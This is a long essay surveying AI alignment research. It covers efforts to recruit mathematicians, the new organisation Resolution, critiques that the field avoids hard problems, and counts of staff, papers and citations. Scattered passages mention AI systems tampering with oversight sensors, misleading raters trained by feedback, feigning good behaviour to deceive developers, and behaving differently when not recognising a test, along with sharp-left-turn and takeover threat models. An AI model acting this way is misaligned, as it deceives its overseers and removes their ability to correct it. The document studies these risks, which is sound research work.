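The method works only if the experimenters already know what the agent wants. Levine points out that, even in principle, nobody can infer both an agent's goals and its beliefs from its behaviour without further assumptions, because many combinations lead to the same behaviour. In safety work, people usually worry most about the goals. After a mathematician has solved the exact problem, someone still has to decide what to assume about those goals, which is an ill-defined problem.

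Levine is open about choosing what he can define. He wants AI to be legible, steerable and cooperative, and calls these "intentionally dry terms" that mathematicians could, with great effort, define and measure. He knows that many safety researchers find them inadequate and use words like "love" and "soul", much as Sutskever did with Aaronson. He also warns about skipping the hard definitions. If a company wants its recommendations to benefit users but measures time spent on the site instead of defining "benefit", content that makes people angry or addicted will score well.

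He hopes that mathematicians will ask which theorems are worth proving. Puzzles can also help them avoid that question. Xiaoyu He, another mathematician concerned about AI, thinks that colleagues cope with heavy subjects by turning to "enticing little puzzles", and calls this their way of dissociating. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), which quotes this remark, also reports Xiaoyu He's view that many unsolved problems in AI safety really are mathematical. A good problem collection could therefore lead such mathematicians to engage with the danger or give them a more respectable way to avoid thinking about it.

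### Had neat problems ever worked?

Levine announced his collection in a forum discussion that began in July 2026 with the post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*. Its author, an academic mathematician, reported that colleagues were panicking about their jobs, and that some of the best were leaving for AI companies without having spent five minutes thinking about whether AI could destroy humanity. The author mostly wanted to talk them out of going, and described recruiting them to alignment as "much more of a stretch goal".

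One participant recalled that MIRI had tried to split alignment into fun little chunks for mathematicians in about 2012 to 2014. Someone then asked whether turning open alignment problems into "nice little" mathematical ones had produced obviously useful work, or had got anyone to take the general arguments seriously who would otherwise have ignored them. People replied by citing Levine's new collection and jobs at ARC, which are further attempts at the same strategy and not evidence that it works.

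There is a little evidence on the second half of the question. The FairBot theorem came from MIRI's circle, and academics have since worked out versions with limited proof lengths, studied programs that simulate each other instead of searching for proofs, and written software to check the cooperation proofs. Some of them might have done so anyway, because game theorists were studying programs that read each other's code before MIRI took an interest. Good examples of people who took up alignment because of a puzzle are harder to find. Christiano was already associated with MIRI when he worked on the Löbian obstacle, and Hilton was already at OpenAI when he entered the ELK contest. Nobody seems to have tracked the other people who worked on these puzzles.

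The most pessimistic reply came from someone who had stopped working on alignment a couple of years earlier. This person thought it wasn't feasible to direct people to the parts of the problem that matter, because those parts require spending years on unresolved questions without switching to easier ones, and few people seem inclined to do that. They thought even three times all the alignment research of the past two decades wouldn't come close to a solution, and they would rather have mathematicians work on ways to increase human intelligence.

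Another participant gave the more specific reason that many of the problems are either too hard or not yet defined, and a working mathematician in the discussion agreed. One example is reasoning about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. An AI choosing between two actions has to do this, because it must consider what would happen if it took each of them. Since the AI is a program, which action it takes is a mathematical fact, so one of the two suppositions contradicts mathematics. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Before mathematicians can look for a better theory, somebody has to list the properties it should have, and that takes philosophy. The participant didn't think this was hopeless, but said that any exact version of the problem must be tractable and still relevant to AI.

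Someone on the other side complained of having shouted for years about approaches that could use mathematical talent now. Their examples were the mathematical work that the British research agency ARIA has been funding, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy's agenda, and a new organisation called Resolution.

Both sides can be right. Newcomers have plenty of exact problems to start on, and solving them may still not solve alignment, as the pessimists suspect. The disagreement matters more now than in 2012, because the neat form that attracts mathematicians to a problem also makes it suitable for an AI. If OpenAI's model can settle a decade-old question for $2,000, a funder has less reason to hire people for that part of the work. The ability to judge which exact questions are worth settling remains scarce, and a list of ready-made problems gives newcomers little practice in it.

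### Resolution

Resolution is a large non-profit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that uses a geometric theory of learning to study how neural networks develop. They include Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* calls for theorists who want to move quickly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, agreed to the grant within six weeks of the first conversation. About a third of the money depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The full $160 million is 32 times the $5 million that people had wanted to offer Tao.

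The founders hope for what they call asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that with enough training and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level. They don't expect to prove this for neural networks, so they plan to prove it under simplifying assumptions about training, then use experiments to bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. Like Steinhardt's versions of the shutdown button, this makes a vague problem exact by leaving out a large part of it, but here the founders say what they have left out and have a plan for putting it back.

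Attracting mathematicians is only one of the reasons Resolution's founders want theory. They expect AI agents to do much of the research, and a proof gives people a way to reject bad work that experiments alone don't. They still suspect that choosing good definitions is the hardest part of mathematics, and they don't believe current AI can judge which theorems are worth proving as well as the best people can. Another reason is that they think safety research at AI companies has narrowed to a few mostly empirical approaches, partly because urgent work crowds out everything else.

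A team working on agent foundations has joined them. Its members wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they were glad to be among researchers "who share our love for theory", though they didn't want their arrival to be taken as approval of everything else Resolution does. Resolution's research directors largely decide what their own teams study and whom they hire.

For now, the organization is looking for experienced researchers and doesn't plan to take on people who still need a lot of mentoring. That excludes many of the talented people in their twenties for whom Yudkowsky had made an exception. The founders acknowledge that this could reduce opportunities for young researchers at a time when they think new ideas are especially valuable. They have asked others to suggest how the field could make room for these researchers.

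## The dispute over whether the field avoids its hard problems

Some critics go further than Resolution's founders and say that most of the field works on problems that hardly matter. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) accused the large majority of AI safety researchers of searching under the streetlight, on problems that are easy but unlikely to decide whether humanity survives, and tried to explain how this had come about. He had hoped that alignment would settle into a paradigm and speed up, but now called that hope "basically dead".

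Wentworth assumes that the field avoids its hard problems. He says that answering every researcher's reasons for their own work would take hundreds of pages, so he links to earlier arguments and focuses on the causes. Someone who rejects his assumption can still ask whether the causes he proposes are real, because they would also operate in a field where the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

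### Who stays and who leaves

His main explanation uses two imaginary computer science graduates. Alice spends a few months on ELK, ARC's problem of the diamond in the vault. She learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, the training scheme that UK AISI studies. He gets some small results and feels he is making progress, so he stays, and funders keep paying him. The funders can easily see that he has produced something, but they can hardly measure whether it makes anyone safer.

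An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 people enter the field, and half work on hard problems and half on easy ones. Each year, half of the people on hard problems and a tenth of those on easy ones give up. After three years, about 6 people are left on the hard problems and 36 on the easy ones. After five years, about 2 are left on the hard problems and 30 on the easy ones.

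In this example, nobody has a taste for puzzles and no employer has tested anyone, so even a field that recruited by lottery could end up working almost entirely on problems that give quick results. But the same process would also move people out of a hopeless line of research, which is good for the field. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems might be the right ones to work on, so his model can't show that the wrong work survived.

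The evidence for the model is anecdotal. One reader of the postmortem had several times spent months on the hard version of the problem, isolated and unfunded, and had burned out each time. Another had wanted to stop grinding out papers but put it off because short grants made visible progress important. The model predicts such experiences, but nobody in the discussion had figures on who leaves and why.

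Yudkowsky had made a related claim in 2022, in item 38 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that the field's most dangerous problems are out of reach, and that selection has filled it with "people who go to work in that field anyways". He thought almost all of them want problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He added that the field can't recognise real progress, so a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. Wentworth's model needs a similar assumption, because funders who could tell that Alice's months on ELK had taught her something valuable might pay her to continue.

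In item 37, Yudkowsky explains why he doesn't expect the field to correct itself. In most fields, optimistic beginners fail, learn how hard the problem is, and become the veterans who warn the next generation. That can't happen if the first serious failure kills everyone. The argument depends on his view that earlier, smaller failures will teach researchers too little, which is one of the main points in dispute. He also gives no evidence for his claims about researchers' motives. Wentworth's model doesn't depend on those claims, since Bob can be entirely sincere.

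Ideas can be selected in a similar way. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI and needs a safety strategy. One adviser says that alignment is incompatible with racing, while another has a theory that, read generously, sometimes allows racing. The company adopts the second adviser's theory, then simplifies it into a version that makes racing even easier to justify. Its researchers will work on the problems that matter under this theory, regardless of how they were tested when they were hired.

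### Turning away from a blank wall

Wentworth thinks people also avoid hard problems before any funder has judged them. His third character, Carol, is studying ELK when she notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Without reliable sensors, people can't see their mistakes or fix them by trial and error. She wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier within seconds.

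On this account, her reasons come afterwards. She may add an assumption and say that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that the easier version is useful marginal progress, or that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't ask whether her work helps with superintelligent AI, because her friends act as if it does. He expects that if someone talks her out of one reason, she will soon give another.

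This makes the model hard to test, since any defence of easier work can count as a symptom of avoidance. Some of Carol's reasons are also serious arguments for tractable research. They could be true even if she thought of them only because she wanted to stop feeling stuck.

Wentworth mentions an informal test at a workshop, where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* at the first attempt. Apparently they very reliably invented an assumption and declared the level impossible without it. If so, people turn away even from well-defined puzzles that certainly have solutions. One reader doubted that alignment researchers do this, because their community rewards people for pointing out new difficulties. Someone else insisted that they do, and said that five years earlier people had openly admitted that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to earn a living.

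### Too little skill

Contest training might make Carol's reaction worse, because it teaches people to expect a place to start. Wentworth's own diagnosis is nearly the opposite. He thinks recruits don't know enough to see where to start on the hard problems. He blames recruitment through student clubs linked to effective altruism, which in his view attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates from fairly typical universities. He wants people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a "physics postdoc", someone doing research after a doctorate in physics. He has tried training people himself and found no substitute for years of study.

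When readers pressed him, Wentworth explained that he was thinking mainly of the many tools of applied mathematics that physicists know, rather than their raw intelligence. Someone who knows enough of these tools may notice that an alignment problem resembles a familiar one and use the tools that worked there.

If Wentworth is right, more demanding technical selection would move the field toward its hard problems, the opposite of what people worried about puzzle-solvers expect. The two views are partly compatible, because a physics postdoc has spent years on research problems with no known answer and a contest winner may not have. But Wentworth never suggests that the field has too many people who are good at exact problems.

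His evidence is mostly his own experience. He says physicists who understand the hard parts tend to see ways to start on them immediately, and he mentions the people he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. But people who attend such a conference have usually found something in the subject they can work on, so they are weak evidence about physicists in general. One reader asked whether anyone had checked that physics postdocs make progress, rather than just spending longer stuck.

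In response to the claim about student clubs, a MATS representative said that only about 20 per cent of its fellows in the previous four programmes had been undergraduates, and that around half were working professionals. In the latest round, student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses and two websites. A club could still have introduced some of them to the subject years earlier, but the figures suggest that most of the field's researchers don't come straight from undergraduate clubs.

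Another reader thought that Wentworth had chosen the wrong talent, and that working without a paradigm requires the ability to form new concepts, move between details and the larger picture, and above all stay confused for a long time. Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. This objection is closer to the worry about puzzle-solvers, because a timed test can't measure how well someone copes with years of confusion. A sceptic answered, also without data, that people who aspired to work this way had never produced anything promising unless they were also visibly very clever.

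### Soares counts the plans

In July 2022, Soares reviewed the field's main proposals and asked whether each addressed a problem he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly start to work far beyond the situations it was trained on, while its good behaviour won't carry over. He compares this to evolution, which shaped humans to have children, but humans invented birth control once they became clever enough.

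Soares's deliberately simple test case is an AI meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, and to keep doing so after its abilities leap ahead. Nobody knows how to build one, even though diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms in a regular lattice. A plan to make AI truthful has to solve the same problem for "truth", which is much harder to define, so Soares thinks such a plan assumes the difficult part has already been done.

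| Soares's verdict | Approaches | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| Attacks part of the hard problem | About 3 | Work by Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy |
| Might help if it succeeded far beyond his expectations | 1 or 2 | Natural abstractions, very ambitious interpretability |
| Might add a little safety if others solve the hard problem | About 2 | Interpretability as practised in 2022 |
| Assumes the problem away or tries to avoid it | At least 9 | ELK, truthful AI, political agreements |

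Natural abstractions is Wentworth's own programme. Its central idea is that very different minds will form many of the same concepts, because facts about the world make those concepts useful. If so, people might be able to find familiar concepts inside an alien mind.

ELK, in the bottom row, is the problem that Wentworth says Alice was right to find hard. Soares thinks the approach it belongs to misses the hard problem. He argues that a tool for reading an AI's knowledge would stop working just when the AI began to think in concepts of its own. The critics agree that the field avoids its hard problems, but they only partly agree on which problems those are.

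Soares's verdicts also depend on the sharp left turn being real, which several of the people he criticised doubted. He wrote most of the survey as dialogues with imaginary versions of them, warned that he was probably misrepresenting some, and didn't check most of the dialogues with the real people. Wentworth replied that his dialogue misstated what he spent most of his time on. Soares acknowledged that MIRI had funded, or offered to fund, nearly everyone whose work he thought would help. The table counts approaches, not people, and he had only an impression that most of the field's working hours went into the bottom row.

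Soares nevertheless thinks alignment is normally hard, not extraordinarily so. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he attributes his pessimism to almost nobody trying to solve it, and he predicts "death by problem not assailed". His own record makes this less convincing. He worked on the problem for a few years and failed, and he expected the research he approved of to take a century at its current pace. A funder could reasonably conclude that the problem is too hard for now.

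### When a solution could do harm

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, goes beyond the complaint that easy problems waste effort and argues that solving some of them could make things worse. Dai, who criticised MIRI's recruiting plan in 2012, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't release an AI until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may release the AI anyway.

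Let $t_L$ be the time until researchers solve the legible problems and $t_I$ the time until they solve the illegible ones. If companies wait only for the legible problems, they release the AI at $t_L$, and people live with the illegible problems for

$$\text{unprotected time} = \max(0,\; t_I - t_L)$$

Suppose $t_L$ is 10 years and $t_I$ is 12, so the unprotected time is two years. If more researchers join the legible problems and solve them in 6 years, the unprotected time grows to six years. If someone makes the illegible problems legible, companies wait the full 12 years and the unprotected time falls to zero. This is why Dai considers making a problem legible almost as good as solving it.

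The conclusion changes if companies don't wait for the legible problems to be solved. If they will release the AI after 7 years regardless, researchers who solve those problems in 6 years instead of 10 make it safer without bringing the release forward. One reader called Dai's premise the "halt assumption" and doubted it. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Dai answered that the argument still works for whichever problems do delay a release. That keeps the argument valid, but applying it requires finding out which problems those are.

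Wentworth distrusted the argument because it advises against doing something good on the grounds that other people will respond badly. He worried instead that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He didn't give the reason there, but it is presumably the difficulty ELK describes, since a model trained on ratings may learn to mislead the raters.

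RLHF also provides the best historical evidence for Dai's side. *What just happened?*, a 2026 post by a former OpenAI researcher, recounts how people motivated by safety developed the method there. OpenAI's testers preferred a model trained with it to one more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI then used RLHF in ChatGPT, whose success brought many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano, who had worked on RLHF, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. This claim can't be tested. The former researcher disputes it but isn't certain that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

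A legible problem needn't be well-posed. Dai suggests that the most legible problem for xAI is probably "wokeness" in its models, and people will never agree on what that means. The Löbian obstacle was exact, yet few executives would have delayed a product because of it. Still, a benchmark score is easy to show to an executive or a minister, so researchers who prefer scored problems will often work on legible ones.

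Readers asked Dai for examples of illegible problems. He had left them out because most people would dismiss a real one as not a problem. That explanation is consistent with his theory but makes the theory hard to check. He soon published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. It includes the risk that AI systems will concentrate wealth and power by coordinating better than people can, and the need for AI to be competent at philosophy before people rely on it for safety research. Dai doubted that even the greatest plausible effort could make the whole list legible to the people who matter. He wrote that one source of hope was that future AI advisers might understand it.

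### The case for tractable work

Most defenders of tractable research accept part of the complaint. Christiano (2022) replied to *AGI Ruin* within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, and that people drift toward whatever is most tractable. He also agreed that nobody has made sure alignment has a solution, unlike research topics that people choose because they look solvable. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* later named the two camps "Prosers", who mostly work on AI built by current methods, and "Poets".

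Christiano's main disagreement was about experiments. People may have only one chance to align the first AI that could take over, but he argued that they can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand. For instance, they can build small models that fail in the same way, or study how an AI might behave well only to deceive its developers. If they solve deception, they can study whatever problems it was hiding.

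Events have supported him on this point. Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more, so a worry that had been speculative could now be studied by experiment. The result also supports Yudkowsky's warning that good behaviour alone proves little, and it doesn't establish that the method will work on an AI that is actively trying to hide.

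In emails that Soares quotes, Stuart Armstrong, who had spent years on theory, drew on his own experience to defend experiments. His team trained an image classifier on faces with words written on them, where the expression and the word always matched. Then it showed the classifier a smiling face with "SAD" on it. The classifier had to detect that two rules fitted its training data and take both into account. Armstrong had concluded that philosophy and mathematics had contributed what they could for the time being, and that practical work like this would produce the next theoretical insights. Soares thought asking people about ambiguous cases was worth doing but shallow. Armstrong said the experiments had already improved his team's understanding, though the team hadn't yet written up all its insights.

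Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose work on truthful AI came first in the survey, gave a more modest defence. He didn't yet see the hard part clearly, and feared that if he attacked it directly, he would later think his work had missed the point. He preferred to build up knowledge around the problem and check from time to time whether the hard part had become clearer. He compared this to Grothendieck's way of doing mathematics, and admitted that he might never solve the problem.

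Christiano and Wentworth argued about this in the discussion of the survey. Christiano's method was to find the hardest difficulty he could describe concretely, try to overcome it, and give up on an approach only after seeing where it got stuck. Wentworth objected that this assumes that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem isn't the hard part. Christiano compared him to someone who tells a cryptographer to stop defending against a known attack because the real difficulty is that security is hard. ARC's work on the diamond in the vault supports Christiano to some extent, since the concrete story revealed general obstacles. But ARC later set part of that problem aside, which is the kind of drift that worries Wentworth.

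Other defenders pointed to the history of AI. For years, some language specialists said that neural networks only matched patterns and made no progress on real understanding, and then larger networks did much of what those specialists had thought impossible. Alignment could surprise its critics in the same way. Christiano had already identified a weakness in this comparison. Engineers could see when a language model worked, but a company can build a profitable AI without solving alignment, so commercial success won't show whether alignment has been solved. Wentworth made an exception for interpretability, which he thought might plausibly solve the core problems if the field had ten times as long as it seemed to have.

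### Leaving the hard part to AI

One of Carol's supposed rationalisations is that AI systems will eventually solve the harder problems. Christiano takes this idea seriously. He expected AI to help generate, criticise and improve research ideas well before it became catastrophically dangerous. He also thought people could check the results, because in almost every field verifying a good idea is much easier than coming up with one.

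By 2026 the first half of this was partly true, mainly for problems whose solutions can be scored. But nobody has shown that it is easy to check something like a new definition of honesty. The hope that solving today's problems will produce an AI able to take on the ill-defined ones therefore depends on an undemonstrated step.

Another difficulty is that AI assistance could make the hard problems arrive sooner. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* points out that an assistant good enough to help with interpretability could probably also help the rest of the company build more powerful AI. It would be surprising if the assistant helped safety more.

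### Do the critics' problems yield?

Critics of tractable work have had few successes of their own, as MIRI's turn away from research suggests. One reader of the postmortem called agent foundations a castle in the clouds and thought the community's biggest mistake had been waiting too long to experiment on real models. Another observed that theorists often disagree about what the hard parts are, and concluded that most of them must be wrong. That reader guessed that persisting with doomed or irrelevant problems had done as much damage as choosing problems because they were tractable. In Wentworth's story, Alice is right to leave ELK, and a field in which nobody ever left a problem would keep working on doomed ones.

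Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky partly defends the critics on this point. He argued that society had put very little effort into alignment, and that MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. MIRI's failure is therefore weak evidence that the problems it worked on are insoluble. But by the same reasoning, Yudkowsky couldn't use MIRI's experience to show that alignment is as hard as he believes.

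A physics doctoral student who read the postmortem asked what to do next. The student had funding for physics but no concrete ideas about alignment, and suspected that MATS would lead straight to streetlight research. One person advised thinking about minds from scratch and studying the existing field as an anthropologist would study aliens. Another recommended MATS as a way to meet people with different views and argue with them. The first replied that the programme would use up the student's motivation and pressure them to do easy work. Someone who defended MATS's mentoring agreed that new researchers shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early. They wanted some new researchers to have one or two years to explore without a six-month deadline, and were already working on a way to provide it.

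## What headcounts, papers and citations show

People who say that most alignment researchers work on easy problems usually rely on their impressions. Counts of staff and papers can be used to test part of that claim. They show how much of the field does theory or conceptual research, and roughly how that share has changed. Because they sort work by subject or method, they can't show how hard a problem is or whether anyone has stated it exactly.

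### Counting people

The fullest recent headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese used web searches and one of Google's AI research tools to find organisations working on technical AI safety, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. He found 67 active organisations with the equivalent of 604 full-time staff, about twice his estimate for 2022. He estimated that about 500 more people worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects.

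He put each organisation in a single category. Adding up his figures for the active ones gives these totals.

| Category | Staff | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Miscellaneous, mostly empirical | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations of AI models | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 12 | 2% |
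| Everything else | 48 | 8% |

The 12 theorists worked at ARC and three other small groups. McAleese also lists when organisations were founded and closed, so earlier numbers can be estimated. Theorists made up about 11 per cent of staff in 2017, 5 per cent in 2022 and 2 per cent in 2025. Their number rose from 12 to about 20, then fell back to 12 when MIRI gave up research, while the rest of the field grew about sixfold between 2017 and 2025. These figures are approximate because McAleese lists only one size for each organisation, even if it grew or shrank.

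A single employer can change a number this small. If Resolution hires 30 theorists with its new grant, it will more than triple the 2025 figure.

Giving each organisation a single category also leaves some theorists uncounted. All 50 people at UK AISI count as working on evaluations, although its alignment team works on debate and complexity theory. If a tenth of them were theorists, the total number of theorists would rise from 12 to 17. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI commented that the center had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing from the list. The researcher added that many academics work on safety without belonging to a self-described safety organisation. Some of these academics are probably theorists, but nobody knows how many.

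Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* counts research agendas instead of organisations, so one company can appear under many headings. Its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and their headcount estimates are wide ranges. They estimate that 100 to 200 people work on reverse-engineering neural networks, 50 to 100 on sparse autoencoders and similar methods, and 5 to 50 on getting useful work from AI systems that might be trying to sabotage it.

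They also estimate that more than 500 people, "in some sense", work on improving models' behaviour through repeated rounds of training. Most are on the teams that prepare AI companies' models for release. McAleese evidently left most of them out, since he lists only 15 people at OpenAI. Adding 500 people to his total would reduce the theorists' share to about 1 per cent, but those 500 belong in the total only if teaching a chatbot to follow instructions counts as safety research.

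Theory accounts for about 65 of the roughly 800 links to papers and posts in the review, or about 8 per cent, but perhaps 2 per cent of the staff. Interpretability has about 200 links and evaluations about 180. Theorists can publish an idea without a team or much computing power, and the reviewers went through every post on the Alignment Forum, where many theorists publish. Even so, Arb Research admits that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about.

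The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), also lists which agendas might help solve each core problem, with 24 under the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 under the difficulty of building an AI that accepts correction. Specifying values is one of the most ill-defined alignment problems. The count of 24 may overstate how much the field works on it directly, because several of the agendas are engineering methods, such as filtering harmful text out of training data or generating better examples. Economists similarly studied an important topic through the parts that suited their methods.

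### Sorting the papers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) give the most detailed breakdown of published research by method. In November 2023 they searched two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work, then followed references from 11 influential papers. They narrowed nearly 2,800 candidates to 383 papers and sorted them into ten categories, which the table combines into five.

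| Kind of work | Papers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tested algorithms, simulated agents, interpretability and real-world tests | 229 | 60% |
| Frameworks for analysis or design, including benchmarks and datasets | 69 | 18% |
| Theoretical frameworks and philosophy | 39 | 10% |
| Algorithms with proofs | 34 | 9% |
| Literature reviews | 12 | 3% |

The third row is the closest to conceptual research, since it includes attempts to formalise vague concepts. The largest subject group, with 110 papers, dealt with noisy or unusual data. A typical problem in this group, how to train a classifier when some of the labels are wrong, is well-posed. The smallest group, with 20 papers, includes MIRI's kind of problem, such as how an agent behaves if it can rewrite its own code. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh noticed a tendency toward "mathematically well-defined problems" in research on safe reinforcement learning.

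Their search probably exaggerated this tendency. They looked for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a lot of ordinary machine learning is about robustness. They also excluded papers that didn't show a clear need for safe algorithms, which may have removed some philosophy papers. They left out forum posts, as they acknowledge.

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, counts roughly two thirds of the papers as proposing or testing a concrete technique, and treats this practical emphasis as a sign of health. Aviation became safer in a similar way, through decades of learning from failures. This is a good argument for problems that show up in survivable failures, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's main worry, which is a failure that kills everyone.

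Conceptual work makes up only a tenth of the wider sample, but it is one of the two main kinds of publication in research on human values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) started with 128 papers from a search and added 44 from their bibliographies. Most of the literature either presented specific techniques or argued about how to think about the problem.

Kirchner and colleagues observed in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) that alignment researchers shared ideas across different media to speed up the exchange, which made it hard for newcomers to get an overview. They collected existing research and analysed it by computer without specifying the subjects in advance. They found that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were emerging in parallel.

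That study describes the field before ChatGPT. A collection of texts also can't show how many people do each kind of work, because a few frequent posters can produce a large share of a field's writing.

### Who works with whom

The recent studies of collaboration are about the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with bias, unfair decisions and other harms from systems already in use. This divide is different from the one between exact and ill-defined problems, but ethics researchers often ask whose values a system should serve, which is one of the hardest questions to state exactly.

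*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, starts from about 102,000 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, then mapped which of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers had written together. About 83 per cent of the collaborations were within either the safety community or the ethics community.

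The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the safety and ethics communities. Roytburg and Miller take this as evidence that contact depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network. Their evidence that the communities are separate is stronger. Only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

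If newcomers mostly write with people from their own community, they may learn its taste in problems from their co-authors. That would be another way for a preference for exact questions to persist after a puzzle test is dropped. The co-authorship network can't confirm this because it shows who worked together, not how they chose their questions.

For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025, about half from each of the two communities, and included preprints from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score how seriously each paper dealt with the other community's concerns, and by its scores 95.4 per cent hardly did so at all.

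About 20 per cent of those papers covered robustness and resistance to attack, and about 10 per cent covered moral reasoning. Of the 59 papers that seriously combined safety and ethics, none covered robustness and 31 per cent covered moral reasoning. Papers that combine the two fields are therefore much more likely to address whose values count. Involving the people a system affects in its design was a method found only in ethics papers. Some ill-defined questions that safety researchers seem to neglect may be studied in another field that they seldom read.

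The model's scores call for some caution because they at first agreed only moderately with the researchers' own, at 0.48 and 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures don't reflect independent judgments.

### What citations reward

Citation counts, like paper counts, may be an imperfect guide to what a field values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a study of how alignment researchers think about value, began with four papers, chosen by expert judgment and because each had more than 1,000 citations. All four are about training models, mostly with human feedback. They have certainly shaped the field, but its best thinking about what values are may be in other papers.

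A benchmark or dataset collects citations because everyone who uses it has to cite it. Suppose that a field publishes 400 experimental papers and 40 theoretical papers a year. Each experimental paper cites 5 of 20 available benchmarks, and each theoretical paper cites 5 of 20 available definitions. The average benchmark then gets

$$\frac{400 \times 5}{20} = 100$$

citations a year, while the average definition gets 10. The theorists depend on their definitions just as much as the experimenters depend on their benchmarks. Benchmarks get ten times as many citations only because ten times as many people write that kind of paper.

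People also cite a benchmark when they argue that it measures the wrong thing. A successful concept can lose citations because people stop giving a reference once everyone knows it. Of the 16 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose by citation count to represent different risks, two are benchmarks and another provides a baseline for later methods to beat. Nobody seems to have measured how large this citation advantage is in alignment. Roytburg and Miller avoided using citations as a measure, partly because citations are a noisy sign of how other researchers received the work.

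Forum posts are undercounted, because the main indexes of peer-reviewed research don't include them and citation databases don't count the links that other posts usually use to refer to them. If a field produces 100 pieces of theory and 100 experiments, and 70 of the theoretical pieces and 20 of the experiments appear only on a forum, a search of the formal literature will find 30 pieces of theory and 80 experiments. Theory will seem to make up 27 per cent of the field when it is really half. Including every post would count some ideas several times, since an author can spread one idea over five posts.

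### Linking people to problems

None of these studies connects how people entered the field with what they chose to study. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) has the closest data, from a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through LessWrong. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability and least about theory. Berg and colleagues suspect this is because progress in the first two is easier to see and measure and brings more prestige. They work at AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, so they have a stake in this explanation.

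The survey also found that researchers overestimate by about two and a half times how much their colleagues value high intelligence, and underestimate how much they value hard work and the ability to collaborate. Someone who relies on these estimates to design an admissions test could therefore give puzzles too much weight.

The survey's data are public and include personality scores, so anyone can check whether certain traits correlate with a preference for theory. But the survey asked which research directions people found promising, which may differ from what they work on, and personality scores don't measure puzzle skill. Nobody seems to have published a dataset that links researchers' contest results or test scores to their later topics. MATS probably has most of the data needed, since it keeps applicants' scores and knows which projects its fellows did.

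Such a study would need a way to tell whether a problem is well-posed. Two experts could read each researcher's description of their problem and separately write down what would count as a solution. If their answers match, the problem is well-posed. The experts shouldn't know how the researcher got into the field. The study should also include forum posts.

One design compares the later topics of applicants just above and just below an admissions threshold. Thresholds are rarely strict, so the difference in topics has to be divided by the difference in the chance of admission:

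$$\text{effect of admission} = \frac{\text{topic share above} - \text{topic share below}}{\text{admission rate above} - \text{admission rate below}}$$

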